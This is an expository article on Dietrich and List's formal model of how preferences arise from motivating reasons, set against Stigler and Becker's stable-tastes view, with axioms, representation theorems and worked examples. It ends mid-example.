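# Dietrich and List's model of how preferences arise from motivating reasons

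## Fixed preferences and the question they leave open

Dietrich and List's model of preference formation is a formal theory of where a person's preferences come from and why they change. Franz Dietrich, of the French research organisation CNRS, and Christian List, then at the London School of Economics, set it out in two papers published in 2013. The model belongs to rational choice theory, also known as decision theory, which is the study of how someone with given preferences and beliefs would rationally act. The economists, philosophers and political scientists who work in this field mostly start from a person's preferences and study what follows from them, but Dietrich and List ask how the person came to have them. They propose that preferences depend on which properties of the options motivate the person at the time, and on a stable "weighing relation" that ranks combinations of such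 properties.

### Preference orders, fundamental and derived

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "A prefers x to y", and distinguishes it from the claim that x is in fact better than y. The alternatives compared can be outcomes, goods, policies or anything else, provided they are mutually exclusive. X denotes the set of alternatives, and x ≽ y means that the person likes x at least as much as y. The person strictly prefers x (x ≻ y) if x ≽ y holds but y ≽ x does not, and is indifferent (x ∼ y) if both hold.

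The relation ≽ is a preference order when it meets two conditions.

- Completeness: for any x and y in X, either x ≽ y or y ≽ x, or both.
- Transitivity: if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z.

Completeness rules out being unable to compare a career in law with a career in music, which is different from liking them equally. Transitivity rules out cycles, such as preferring tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea. Someone whose preferences meet both conditions can rank any finite set of alternatives from best to worst, possibly with ties.

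Decision theorists distinguish fundamental preferences from derived ones. Fundamental preferences rank outcomes described in enough detail to include everything the person cares about. Derived preferences rank actions, or other prospects with uncertain results, by the outcomes the person believes they will bring. Suppose a commuter cares only about reaching work on time. Her utility, a number that represents how much she wants an outcome, is 1 for arriving on time and 0 for arriving late. The expected utility of an action is the sum, over its possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its utility. She thinks the train will be on time with probability 0.9 and the bus with probability 0.7, so these are also their expected utilities, and she prefers the train. Then she reads that a signal has failed, lowers her estimate for the train to 0.4, and prefers the bus. New information has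 reversed her derived preference between the train and the bus without changing her fundamental preference for arriving on time.

In *Where do preferences come from?*, Dietrich and List (2012) distinguish two assumptions of the standard theory that are usually made together. The first is that preferences are fixed. New information can change how a rational person ranks actions, but not the person's fundamental ranking of fully specified outcomes, from which the ranking of actions is derived. The second is that preferences are exogenously given, meaning that the theory takes them as inputs and doesn't explain how they formed. Both assumptions fit a picture of agency that goes back to David Hume, in which beliefs are subject to evidence but desires are not. Hume held that a person could prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger without being irrational.

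Economists use the assumption of fixed preferences for evaluation as well as prediction. According to *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, a critical study of how behavioural economists treat inconsistent choices, neoclassical economists standardly assume that people have stable preferences that do not depend on context, and use the satisfaction of those preferences as their main standard for judging outcomes. Judging a policy this way requires there to be one set of preferences to satisfy.

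### Stable tastes and changing prices

The obvious objection is that people's tastes plainly change. The Chicago economists George Stigler and Gary Becker addressed it in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977). The maxim that there is no disputing about tastes usually means that an argument is over once the parties have traced it to a difference in taste. Stigler and Becker proposed another reading, in which tastes (here, fundamental preferences) "neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people", and one does not argue over them for the same reason that one does not argue over the Rocky Mountains.

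Stigler and Becker defended fixed tastes on methodological grounds. They argued that economists who explain a change in behaviour by a change in taste can take the inquiry no further and must hand it to psychologists or, as they jokingly put it, phrenologists. If economists hold tastes constant, they have to keep looking for a difference in prices or incomes. Stigler and Becker granted that nobody can prove the thesis directly. They wanted readers to judge it by its results, so they applied it to the phenomena that seemed hardest for it to explain, including addiction and fashion.

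The argument relies on a revised theory of the consumer. Households combine market goods with their own time and skills to produce what Stigler and Becker call commodities, such as the appreciation of music, and draw satisfaction from these rather than directly from the goods. A household maximises a utility function U(Z₁, …, Zₘ), where each Z is the amount of one commodity and depends on the goods, time, human capital (skills and knowledge) and other inputs used to produce it. Commodities have no market price because nobody sells them, but each has a "shadow price", which is the cost to the household of producing one more unit. The function U never changes, but shadow prices do, partly in response to a person's own past consumption.

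Alfred Marshall, the Victorian economist, described a taste for good music as one that grows stronger the more a person listens. Stigler and Becker say instead that the listener has accumulated capital. A trained listener gets more appreciation from an hour at a concert, so the shadow price of appreciation falls and the listener consumes more of it, as people do with other goods when a price falls.

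With heroin the effect is reversed. The commodity is euphoria, and consuming it now runs down the stock of "euphoric capital", so each later unit costs more to produce. The user therefore consumes less euphoria over time but may take more heroin. Suppose one dose at first yields 10 units of euphoria and later only 5, and the user, facing a doubled price per unit, cuts back from 10 units to 8. Those 8 units now take 1.6 doses, so heroin use has risen by more than half while euphoria has fallen by a fifth, with no change in what the user wants. Heroin use rises only when demand for euphoria is inelastic, meaning that it responds weakly to price. Stigler and Becker therefore argued that inelastic demand causes addiction, reversing the common explanation that addiction makes demand inelastic. They also predicted that a tax on a harmfully addictive good will do little to reduce addicts' use and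 will mostly take their money, whereas a tax on a beneficially addictive good will cut consumption a good deal.

Changes in fashion get a similar explanation. On this account, people who once wanted a bustle and now would not wear one have not changed their tastes, because the commodity they wanted all along was social distinction. Distinction is scarce, so when some people gain it by taking up a new style, others lose a little and must follow the style to regain it. This would also explain why there is more fashion in furniture than in housing, which lasts longer and is therefore more expensive to keep in fashion, and why there is none in automobile pistons, which nobody sees. The account implies that rich countries will pay more attention to fashion than poor ones, even if tastes are the same in both.

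These explanations are genuine, and they show why it is useful to assume fixed preferences. A theorist who can invoke a change of taste whenever the analysis gets stuck can account for any behaviour after the fact. Stigler and Becker called such appeals "a convenient crutch" and complained of the "endless degrees of freedom" that they bring. Explanations based on prices and incomes are more constrained, because economists already have general results about how people respond to them. In *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change*, which presents an earlier version of their approach, Dietrich and List (2011) call the standard picture elegant and parsimonious and warn against underestimating its explanatory power.

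### How much the stability costs

The standard reply is that those who make the charge of arbitrariness are open to it themselves. Bradley (2009), in *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, objected that keeping tastes constant requires suppositions about changes in people's underlying beliefs, and that these may be just as ad hoc as the changes of taste they replace, with no more evidence to constrain them. In the working-paper version of the article, Bradley (2008) compared three models. The first lets only the person's information vary, the second also lets prior beliefs vary, and the third adds fundamental desires. A theorist who uses either of the first two has to attribute every change to beliefs.

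The strength of this reply depends on the case. Stigler and Becker had an answer for addiction, since economists can estimate the elasticity of demand independently, from the effects of changing input prices, and so check whether an addiction is of the kind the theory requires. Even there, a rival explanation has some support. Strohmaier and Messerli (2024), in *Preference Change*, point out that heroin interferes with the nervous system. If preferences are mental states that the nervous system realises, it would be surprising if the drug left all the fundamental ones unchanged. They add that generality is no reason to favour stable tastes, because models with changeable preferences typically include stable preferences as a special case. Strohmaier and Messerli think Stigler and Becker could instead have fairly said in 1977 that nobody had yet built a comparably rigorous model of changing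 preferences.

The claim that tastes are much the same in everyone is more vulnerable. Dasgupta, Gangadharan and colleagues (2014), whose paper borrows Stigler and Becker's title, *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, ran a field experiment within the same framework. They used a randomised intervention to change the participants' opportunities, and measured their confidence, competitiveness and attitudes to risk. People differed considerably from one another at any one time. Over time, attitudes to risk and competition varied with a person's circumstances, as the framework allows, while confidence seemed to depend on past experience. These results give mixed support to the claim that tastes are stable and count against the claim that they are uniform, although a determined follower of Stigler and Becker could attribute the differences between people to unobserved differences in their human capital.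 Stigler and Becker said they would welcome an explanation, from any discipline, of why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart.

### The businessman and the plane crash

Dietrich and List give the example of a capitalist businessman who survives a plane crash and then decides to devote his life to charity. In their 2011 paper, they add a workaholic whose priorities change after an illness, an ageing person whose bodily changes alter their way of life, and someone who gives up racist preferences after bonding with a new neighbour of a different racial background. They find it unsatisfactory to suggest that all these people merely acquired information.

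The businessman may have learned from the crash that he might die sooner than he had supposed. That belief could well change some derived preferences, such as how much to save for old age. But he could spend a shorter life making money as easily as giving it away, and the crash taught him nothing about what charities do or whom they help. Nor did it change his income or the cost of giving. To keep his tastes constant in Stigler and Becker's manner, one would have to posit a commodity, perhaps "meaning", and a stock of capital that the crash altered so that the same donation now produces more of it. As Bradley complains, we would have no evidence of this stock's existence or size apart from his changed behaviour.

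Dietrich and List (2013), in *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, redescribe the case in their own terms. They allow that some of the man's beliefs may have changed, but they hold that the important change is that new reasons, other-regarding or non-economic ones, have come to motivate him. He always knew that a life of charity helps other people, but now that fact motivates him. The case is invented, so it cannot show how often such changes occur, and a defender of fixed preferences may still try to redescribe it as learning. But it raises a question the standard theory cannot answer: how could a person who already had the relevant facts come to rank two ways of life differently?

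The same gap appears when people argue. Suppose two citizens have shared all their information and still rank two policies differently. If their fundamental preferences cannot change, more discussion will not bring them to agree, and they can only combine their rankings by some voting rule. Dietrich and List note that this yields at best a compromise, leaves the disagreement unresolved, and runs into the paradoxes of aggregation that social choice theorists have studied since Condorcet. Fixed preferences also fit poorly with a common view of agency, which Dietrich and List take from John Rawls, that people can form and revise their idea of a good life as well as pursue it.

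### Precursors and the sequence of papers

The idea that preferences depend on features of the options predates Dietrich and List's work. Kelvin Lancaster argued in 1966 that consumers' preferences over goods depend on the goods' characteristics, so that someone choosing a car is choosing among amounts of speed, comfort and other characteristics. In 1991 the philosopher Philip Pettit made a related point about preferences and the properties of alternatives in general. In multi-attribute utility theory, which Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa developed, an analyst scores each option on several attributes, such as cost and safety, and combines the scores into an overall utility. Dietrich and List also credit the logician Georg Henrik von Wright, who in 1963 distinguished preferences that rest on reasons from "intrinsic" ones that do not. Dietrich and List add that the properties that count can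 vary. Two people, or one person before and after a crash, may face options with the same properties but respond to different ones.

Dietrich and List developed the model in several papers at once, and the publication dates don't show the order in which they wrote them. The 2011 article in the *Journal of Theoretical Politics* goes back to a draft of July 2009. It places alternatives in a space with several dimensions, such as left to right and religious to secular for a party's platform, only some of which matter to a given voter. The *Noûs* paper followed in October 2009 and was published in 2013. It sets out the philosophical theory: what a reason is, how the reasons that move people differ from the reasons that ought to move them, and what deliberation can change. The paper in the *International Journal of Game Theory*, begun in 2010, finished in March 2012 and also published in 2013,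 concentrates on how preferences form and change, whether evidence could refute the account, and an application to games. Its first theorem is a variant of one in the *Noûs* paper, and its second is new. In *Reasons, rationality, and choice*, an overview of the joint project, List groups these papers with two 2016 articles in *Economics and Philosophy*, on context-dependent choice and on mentalism versus behaviourism in economics, and a 2017 article in *The Philosophical Review* on the representation of moral theories.

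## The model: salient properties and a stable weighing relation

Dietrich and List explain the businessman's change of heart with a model that has four parts. The first is a set X of alternatives, which for now are fully described and free of uncertainty. The second is a set of properties that the alternatives may have. The third is a motivational state, which picks out some of those properties, and the fourth is a weighing relation, which ranks combinations of properties.

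### Properties and motivational states

A property is a feature that each alternative in X either has or lacks, as a dinner is either vegetarian or not. In the game theory paper, Dietrich and List treat two properties as distinct even if the same alternatives have them. In an election, the candidates aged 50 or over may be exactly those with 25 years of political experience, yet a voter may respond to the experience and not to the age. Distinguishing such properties allows for framing effects, in which redescribing the same options changes people's preferences.

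The motivational state M is the set of properties that motivate a person at a given time. After suffering from gallstones, someone may start choosing food because it is healthy and stop caring whether it tastes rich, so M gains one property and loses another. Which sets of properties can be motivational states is a psychological question. In the simplest case, any set can. But some properties may crowd out others. In 1970, Richard Titmuss compared unpaid blood donors in Britain with paid donors in the United States and suggested that people who think about the money may lose sight of the good a donation does.

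What makes a property motivating? Dietrich and List sketch three accounts.

- Conceptualisation: a property motivates as soon as the person distinguishes the alternatives that have it from those that lack it. Nobody sorts states of the world by whether the number of grains of sand is even, so that property cannot motivate anyone.
- Qualitative understanding: the person must also grasp what the property is like. A policy-maker may know that a certain foreign policy leads to war and remain unmoved because she has no real sense of what a war involves.
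- Attention: a property motivates only if the person focuses on it or uses it as a criterion, and people cannot attend to everything they understand.

Dietrich and List do not choose between these accounts. They take M as given, so their formal results hold whichever account is right, but the formalism alone is not enough to work out what a particular person's M contains.

Dietrich and List call the properties in M motivating reasons, and distinguish them from normative reasons, which bear on the preferences the person ought to have. The danger a reckless driver poses to other people is a normative reason for him to slow down, even if it does not motivate him. The formulas below concern motivating reasons and actual preferences. Replacing M with a set N of normative reasons makes the same formulas describe the preferences a person ought to have, but a moral or prudential theory must then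 specify both N and the right way to weigh its members.

### One ranking, many preference orders

Write M(x) for the set of those properties in M that alternative x has. This is all that x amounts to from the point of view of someone in state M. The weighing relation, written ≥, compares such combinations of properties, with > for "ranks strictly above". Dietrich and List call a person's preferences property-based if a single weighing relation generates them in every possible state, according to this rule:

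**x ≽ y in state M if and only if M(x) ≥ M(y).**

A person in state M likes x at least as much as y exactly when her weighing relation ranks x's motivating properties at least as high as y's. The weighing relation stays fixed even when M changes from one occasion to the next.

Dietrich and List illustrate the rule with four cakes and two properties, S (the cake is sweet) and H (the cake is healthy). Cake a is sweet and healthy, b is healthy but not sweet, c is sweet but unhealthy, and d is neither. Any combination of S and H can be salient, which makes four possible states. Suppose the person's weighing relation is

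{S, H} > {H} > {S} > ∅,

where ∅ is the empty combination. The middle columns of the table show M(x) for each cake, and the last column shows the preference order that results.

| State M | a | b | c | d | Preference order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {S, H} | {S, H} | {H} | {S} | ∅ | a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ d |
| {S} | {S} | ∅ | {S} | ∅ | a ∼ c ≻ b ∼ d |
| {H} | {H} | {H} | ∅ | ∅ | a ∼ b ≻ c ∼ d |
| ∅ | ∅ | ∅ | ∅ | ∅ | a ∼ b ∼ c ∼ d |

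When both properties are salient, the person prefers b, the healthy cake, to c, the sweet one, because she ranks {H} above {S}. When only sweetness is salient, she prefers c, because b isn't sweet. Her preference changes even though she has learned nothing about either cake and still weighs sweetness and health as she did before.

The rule is quite restrictive. There are 75 ways to order four cakes if ties are allowed, so if each of the four states could have any order, there would be 75⁴ possibilities, or more than 31 million. Only 75 remain if preferences are property-based, one for each way of ordering the four combinations, and the order in state {S, H} determines the orders in the other three states.

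In this example the preferences determine the whole weighing relation, because the alternatives present all four combinations in state {S, H}. In general, preferences determine the relation only for pairs of combinations that two alternatives present in the same possible state. The ranking of any other pair doesn't affect the preferences, so Dietrich and List call the weighing relation "essentially unique".

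Dietrich and List leave open how to interpret the weighing relation. If a person's relation puts {H} above {S}, this may mean only that she is disposed to prefer an alternative whose only salient property is H to one whose only salient property is S. On a richer, "cognitivist" reading, she judges {H} to be the better combination. She doesn't need conscious access to the ranking on either reading. In their follow-up work, *Reason-Based Rationalization* (2013), they call the relation a "fundamental preference relation" over bundles of properties, make M a function of the context, and admit properties that depend on the context, such as an apple's not being the last one in the basket.

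The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) uses the term "two-layer structure" for theories that model preferences together with the reasons behind them. In one such theory, by Dick de Jongh and Fenrong Liu, a person ranks single properties by priority and prefers whichever alternative has the most important property that the other lacks. Dietrich and List point out that a change of preference then requires a change in the priorities, whereas in their own model preferences can change while the underlying ranking stays the same.

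### Two axioms and a theorem

Dietrich and List use a representation theorem to answer any critic who might suspect that the weighing relation is a convenient invention. Such a theorem is a proof that preferences have a certain structure if and only if they meet some simpler conditions. Theirs has two conditions, neither of which mentions a weighing relation.

- **Axiom 1.** The person is indifferent between alternatives that have the same motivating properties. In symbols: if M(x) = M(y), then x ∼ y in state M.
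- **Axiom 2.** If more properties become motivating, but neither of two alternatives has any of the new ones, the preference between those two stays the same. In symbols: if M ⊆ M′ and neither x nor y has any property in M′ \ M (the properties in M′ but not in M), then x ≽ y in state M if and only if x ≽ y in state M′.

The strength of Axiom 1 depends on what makes a property motivating. If a person is motivated by whatever she conceptualises or attends to, the axiom is true almost by definition, since she either doesn't distinguish between the two alternatives or doesn't attend to the difference. Dietrich and List regard the axiom as a substantive psychological hypothesis if motivation requires qualitative understanding. It would then be false of someone whose preferences depend on a risk she understands only abstractly.

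Dietrich and List discuss an apparent counterexample to Axiom 2. A man prefers dinner at McDonald's to dinner at an organic vegan restaurant that serves no alcohol. Then the property "Bordeaux wine is served" becomes salient to him. This makes him think of finer food, and he now prefers the vegan restaurant, though neither place serves wine. Dietrich and List reply that a second property, "the food is sophisticated", has also become salient, and that the vegan restaurant has this property. This is a reasonable description of the case, but a theorist can rescue Axiom 2 from any counterexample by adding properties to M after the fact. The defence is therefore convincing only when something other than the changed preference shows that the extra property has become salient.

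**Theorem 1.** Suppose that whenever two motivational states are possible, the set of properties they share is also a possible motivational state. Then a person's preferences across all possible states satisfy Axioms 1 and 2 if and only if those preferences are property-based.

It is easy to check that property-based preferences satisfy the axioms. The converse is harder to prove, because it requires constructing a weighing relation from the preferences. The obvious method is to set M(x) ≥ M(y) whenever the person likes x at least as much as y in state M. But the same two combinations of properties might appear again, in another state and with other alternatives, and get the opposite ranking.

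The cakes show why a person cannot rank the same two combinations differently in different states. Cakes c and d present the combinations {S} and ∅ in state {S, H}, and cakes a and b present the same combinations in state {S}. Suppose the person prefers c to d in state {S, H}. Neither c nor d is healthy, so by Axiom 2 she also prefers c to d in state {S}. In that state, a and c have the same salient properties, as do b and d, so by Axiom 1 she is indifferent between the cakes in each pair. By transitivity, she prefers a to b in state {S}, so she cannot prefer b to a.

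Dietrich and List's general proof works the same way. Suppose x and y have the same motivating properties in state M as x′ and y′, respectively, have in state M′. All these properties belong to both states, and so to M ∩ M′. Moving from M to the intersection therefore removes only properties that x and y both lack, so by Axiom 2 the preference between them does not change. The same is true of x′ and y′ when moving from M′. In the intersection, x and x′ have the same motivating properties, as do y and y′, so by Axiom 1 and transitivity the person must rank x against y as she ranks x′ against y′.

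The proof compares two states through their intersection, so the intersection must also be a state the person could be in. Dietrich and List show with an abstract counterexample that the theorem fails otherwise. In a version of it about flats, flat 1 is cheap and central, flat 2 is cheap and quiet, and flat 3 has none of these properties. The possible states are {cheap, central}, {cheap, quiet} and {cheap, central, quiet}, so price can motivate the person only together with another property.

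- In state {cheap, central}, she prefers flat 2 to the other two and is indifferent between those.
- In state {cheap, quiet}, she is indifferent between flats 2 and 3 and prefers both to flat 1.
- When all three properties are salient, she is indifferent between all the flats.

These preferences satisfy both axioms, but no weighing relation generates them. In state {cheap, central}, flat 2's only salient property is that it is cheap, and flat 3 has none, so her preference for flat 2 requires {cheap} > ∅. In state {cheap, quiet}, flat 1's only salient property is that it is cheap, so her preference for flat 3 requires ∅ > {cheap}. If she could also be in a state where only price was salient, the axioms would force her to rank {cheap} and ∅ consistently. The theorem can still apply when one motive crowds out another. For example, it applies if money and charity can each motivate someone but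 never together, provided that she can also be in a state where neither does.

### When properties interact

Axiom 2 concerns new properties that both alternatives lack. A stronger condition extends the same requirement to new properties that both alternatives have, as one might expect, since these do not distinguish the alternatives either.

- **Axiom 3.** If more properties become motivating, but each new one belongs either to both of two alternatives or to neither, the preference between those two stays the same. In symbols: if M ⊆ M′ and, for every property P in M′ \ M, x has P if and only if y has P, then x ≽ y in state M if and only if x ≽ y in state M′.

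Dietrich and List's second theorem assumes that every subset of a possible state is also a possible state. Under this assumption, preferences satisfy Axioms 1 and 3 if and only if some separable weighing relation generates them. A weighing relation is separable if adding the same properties to two combinations never changes their ranking: A ≥ B if and only if A ∪ C ≥ B ∪ C, for any set of properties C that overlaps with neither A nor B and can occur together with each. The proof takes the weighing relation from Theorem 1 and redefines it so that it compares two combinations after removing the properties they share.

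Dietrich and List do not insist on Axiom 3, because it excludes cases in which the effect of one property depends on another. Suppose a guest prefers a salad to a stew because the salad is light. Then it becomes salient to her that the party is outdoors in January, which she already knew. The new property, "eaten outdoors in winter", belongs to both dishes, but it may well make her prefer the stew, because warmth matters more in the cold. Axiom 2 allows this reversal, while Axiom 3 rules it out. The guest seems neither irrational nor even unusual, so the weaker Axiom 2 is better for a general theory.

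### Cycles in the weighing relation

Theorem 1 does not guarantee that the weighing relation is transitive, although every preference order it generates is. Dietrich and List show this with three cars, each of which has exactly two of the properties fast (F), big (B) and environmentally friendly (E). A Hummer is fast and big, a Beetle is fast and environmentally friendly, and a Hybrid is big and environmentally friendly. In state {F, B} the buyer prefers the Hummer to the Beetle and the Beetle to the Hybrid. Since only F and B are salient, the Beetle counts as merely fast and the Hybrid as merely big, so {F} > {B}. Her preferences in state {B, E} give {B} > {E}, and those in state {E, F} give {E} > {F}, so the weighing relation is cyclic. Her preferences within each state are still transitive, because she never compares {F}, {B} and {E} all in the same state. The cycle would be impossible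 if the market also offered a car that was only fast, one that was only big, one that was only environmentally friendly and one that was none of these (Dietrich and List suggest a Ferrari, an old diesel van, an "Eco-Prius" and an East German Trabant), since the buyer would have to rank them all when all three properties were salient. Dietrich and List call a set of properties "weakly independent" if, for every combination of them that can occur, some alternative has exactly those properties and no others from the set. They prove that under this condition Axioms 1 and 2 guarantee a complete and transitive weighing relation, as long as any two possible states are both contained in some larger possible state.

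The cycle can show up in the buyer's choices if the options affect her motivational state. Suppose that whenever she compares two cars, only the properties that distinguish them are salient. The Beetle and the Hybrid are equally green, so F and B are salient and she takes the Beetle. The Hybrid and the Hummer are both big, so F and G are salient and she takes the Hybrid. The Hummer and the Beetle are both fast, so B and G are salient and she takes the Hummer. No single preference order could produce these choices, but Dietrich and List's model accounts for them with one weighing relation and three motivational states.

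### Weights and uncertain prospects

In an important special case, each property P has a numerical weight w(P), which is positive if the property counts in an alternative's favour and negative if it counts against. A person in state M then prefers the alternative whose motivating properties have the higher total weight. A weight of 2 for healthy and 1 for sweet reproduces all four preference orders over the cakes. Additive weights always yield a separable weighing relation, and they fit the way philosophers usually speak of weighing reasons for and against an action. Dietrich and List observe that separability is needed to say without qualification that a reason counts in favour of something. Without it, whether a reason counts in favour depends on which other reasons are present, as particularists or holists about reasons maintain.

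A property in this model either motivates or does not, but salience could also come in degrees. Hyland, Kraus and Wooldridge, in *Salient Preference Dynamics*, prove a representation theorem for an additive model with graded salience. Each feature of an option has a fixed value, weighted by the share of attention the person gives that feature. In their example, a student assigns computer science a value of 50 for salary and 20 for difficulty, and medicine 80 and 10. With equal attention to both features, medicine wins by 45 to 35. If salary gets only a fifth of the attention, computer science wins by 26 to 24. The preference reverses once salary's share drops below a quarter, so a gradual shift of attention can change a choice while every feature keeps some of the person's attention.

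To cover choices under uncertainty, Dietrich and List extend the model so that preferences range over prospects, which are probability distributions over the alternatives in X. They assume that within any one motivational state the person ranks prospects by expected utility. Axiom 1 stays the same, applied to prospects that yield one alternative for certain. Axiom 2 now requires that newly motivating properties not change the preference between two prospects if both give those properties zero probability.

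Their Theorem 2* replaces the weighing relation with a weighing function W, which assigns a number to every combination of properties. Suppose that the set of properties is weakly independent and, as before, that any two possible states are contained in some larger one. Then preferences over prospects satisfy the two revised axioms if and only if there is a single function W such that, in every state M, the person ranks prospects by the expected value of W(M(x)). Each state thus has its own utility function, u(x) = W(M(x)), derived from the same W.

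In the cake example, suppose W is 3 for {S, H}, 2 for {H}, 1 for {S} and 0 for ∅. A baker offers either cake b, which is healthy but not sweet, or a lucky dip with an even chance of a (sweet and healthy) or d (neither). If both properties are salient, b is worth 2 and the dip is worth ½ × 3 + ½ × 0 = 1.5, so the customer takes b. If only sweetness is salient, b is worth 0 and the dip is worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5, so she takes the dip. Her beliefs about the odds are the same in both cases. When both properties are salient, a ranking of the combinations is not enough to determine her choice. If W were 5 instead of 3 for {S, H}, the ranking would be the same, but the dip would be worth 2.5 and she would take it.

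Standard rational choice theory is the special case in which M never changes and is large enough to put no restriction on the utilities of individual alternatives. It is large enough if any two alternatives differ in at least one property in M, because W can then give each alternative any utility. With M fixed, the utilities are fixed too, so a person's preferences over prospects can change only if the probabilities do, as in the commuter's case.

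## Does the model explain real preference change?

Dietrich and List apply their model to the prisoners' dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In their version, the payoffs are amounts of money, and player 1's is listed first.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
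| **Player 1 cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whether two people with these payoffs face a dilemma depends on what motivates them. The relevant properties have the form "player 1 gets 2". A self-interested player responds only to properties about her own money, while an other-regarding player responds to properties about either player's money. Both kinds of player have the same weighing relation, which ranks combinations of properties by the sum of the payoffs in them. Player 1 therefore values the four outcomes as follows.

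| Player 1 | Player 2 | Value if only her own payoff is salient | Value if both payoffs are salient |
|---|---|---|---|
| cooperates | cooperates | 2 | 4 |
| cooperates | defects | 0 | 3 |
| defects | cooperates | 3 | 3 |
| defects | defects | 1 | 2 |

If only her own payoff is salient, player 1 does better by defecting, by 3 to 2 if the other player cooperates and by 1 to 0 if the other defects. If both payoffs are salient, she compares the totals and prefers to cooperate, by 4 to 3 or by 3 to 2, so cooperation becomes her dominant strategy. Two other-regarding players therefore both cooperate. When an other-regarding player meets a self-interested one, she cooperates, the other defects, and she gets nothing. She would cooperate even if she knew the other would defect, because 3 units for the other player are more than 2 units split between them. Someone who cooperates only with cooperators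 would need a different weighing relation, or a further salient property such as "one player exploits the other". Dietrich and List acknowledge that the model yields a prediction only when combined with a hypothesis about which situations make the other player's payoff salient.

A defender of fixed preferences can easily explain the difference if the self-interested and the other-regarding player are different people, since the standard theory lets people have different utility functions. It is harder to explain why a single person defects one week and cooperates the next. The defender can reply that the table doesn't describe the outcomes fully. Perhaps defecting sometimes leaves the player feeling guilty, which she counts as a loss of two units. Defecting always earns her one unit more than cooperating, so she defects as long as she puts the probability of guilt below one half. Once she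 learns from experience that it is higher, she cooperates. On this account she has never cared about the other player's money, and only her belief about how likely she is to feel guilty has changed, not her preferences over money and guilt.

### Redescription as learning

The same method works for other cases. The theorist divides each alternative into more specific ones, which the person ranks in a fixed way, and treats the original alternative as a gamble over them. Any reversal of preference can then be explained as a change in probabilities. Dietrich and List accept this explanation for some preference changes, but they give three formal reasons why it cannot account for all of them.

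One is that the person would have to revise her probabilities by Bayes's rule, the standard rule for updating on evidence. A preference for x over y could reverse only if the good outcomes of x became less likely relative to those of y and the evidence warranted this. The rule also can't raise a probability from zero, so the player must have given guilt some probability from the start. The recipe therefore fails for anyone whose preference changes because of something that had never occurred to her.

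Another reason is that someone whose preferences change only through learning never has cause to restrict her future choices. Dietrich and List's counterexample is a man fighting an alcohol addiction, who stays out of a bar because he expects the pleasures of wine to become salient inside. Suppose he gives a weight of 2 to staying sober, 1 to being with friends and 3 to the pleasures of wine. Outside the bar, only sobriety and friends are salient, so he prefers going in for a soft drink (3) to staying out (2), and staying out to going in and drinking wine (1). Inside, the pleasures of wine are salient too, so drinking wine is worth 4 and the soft drink still 3. He foresees this and stays out. If his preferences were going to stay the same inside, he would go in and order the soft drink.

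This example counts against explaining every change by learning, but less clearly against the view that preferences are fixed. *Revealed Deliberate Preference Change* (Boissonnet, Ghersengorin and Gleyze 2022), which presents a related model of how people revise their preferences, cites work by the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer on people who choose a smaller set of options to avoid temptation. If people have preferences over such sets, the drinker can have a stable preference for an evening when wine isn't available.

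The remaining formal objection is that Bayesian learning would make many changes of preference irreversible, because evidence rules out some of the finer outcomes and later evidence can't bring them back. But people can reverse their preferences whenever they get relevant news. The commuter who switched to the bus when she read about the signal failure will go back to the train when she reads that engineers have repaired it. The objection does hold for people who switch without any news. A customer who wants the healthy cake whenever she comes from the gym and the sweet one whenever she comes from the cinema learns nothing about cakes on the way. The theorist could still treat a cake after the gym and a cake after the cinema as different alternatives, but Dietrich and List warn that the number of alternatives would then explode. With ten yes-or-no features of the customer's situation, four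 cakes would become 4,096 alternatives.

That number matters because the person is supposed to have beliefs and preferences about all of these alternatives. Dietrich and List find this psychologically implausible. In their view, the standard theory could keep its simple assumption about preferences only by ascribing a very complicated mind to the person. This objection won't persuade economists who use preferences merely to summarise behaviour, since they don't ascribe such a mind to anyone. Strohmaier and Messerli make the general point that revising preferences takes mental effort only if preferences are real mental states.

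Some choices vary with context without any learning or change of motivational state, because the salient properties may themselves depend on the context, as with the last apple in the basket. In his 2023 blog post *Dietrich and List on reasons*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz regards the model as multi-attribute utility theory with some added flexibility, which he thinks is not needed to explain choices that depend on the menu. If taking the last apple is rude and taking one of many is not, these are different alternatives, and a person's ranking of them need never change. The model is therefore most useful when a person's choice changes even though nothing she cares about differs between the two occasions.

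### Stable preferences over perceived options

Dietrich and List themselves suggest a better way to keep preferences fixed. They distinguish the alternatives as the theorist describes them from the alternatives as the person perceives them, and call this a "double-ontology" account. In each context C, a perception function p_C takes every alternative x to a perceived alternative p_C(x). The person has one stable ranking, ≥, of perceived alternatives, and it determines her preferences in each context:

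**x ≽ y in context C if and only if p_C(x) ≥ p_C(y).**

Someone who perceives a caffè latte and an Australian flat white as the same drink is indifferent between them. If she comes to perceive them as different, she may prefer one, even though her ranking of perceived drinks has not changed. The original model is the special case in which a person perceives an alternative x in context C as the set of its salient properties, p_C(x). The weighing relation is then a preference relation over perceived alternatives. In the prisoners' dilemma, a self-interested player perceives mutual cooperation as "I get 2", and an other-regarding player perceives it as "we each get 2".

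This differs from redescription as learning, because the self-interested player needn't be ignorant of anything. She could state the other player's payoff if asked. The double-ontology account therefore avoids the constraints of Bayesian updating and can accommodate people who switch back and forth.

Dietrich and List think that the choice between the two readings is partly a matter of interpretation, and that psychology may have to settle it. Records of choices can't settle it on their own, because both readings imply the same choices. The relevant evidence would be about how people perceive their options. Economists who accept the double-ontology reading can keep assuming stable preferences, as Stigler and Becker do, but they have to give up the idea that only information can change how someone ranks two fully described outcomes.

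### What a fixed weighing relation excludes

Strohmaier and Messerli object that the model leaves out some changes of preference altogether. Their example is a student called Paris, who is choosing a degree. Two properties can motivate her: that a great professor teaches the course (G) and that it includes a lot of mathematics (L). Medicine has only G, physics has only L, and biology has neither. Suppose her weighing relation is

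{G} > ∅ > {L, G} > {L}.

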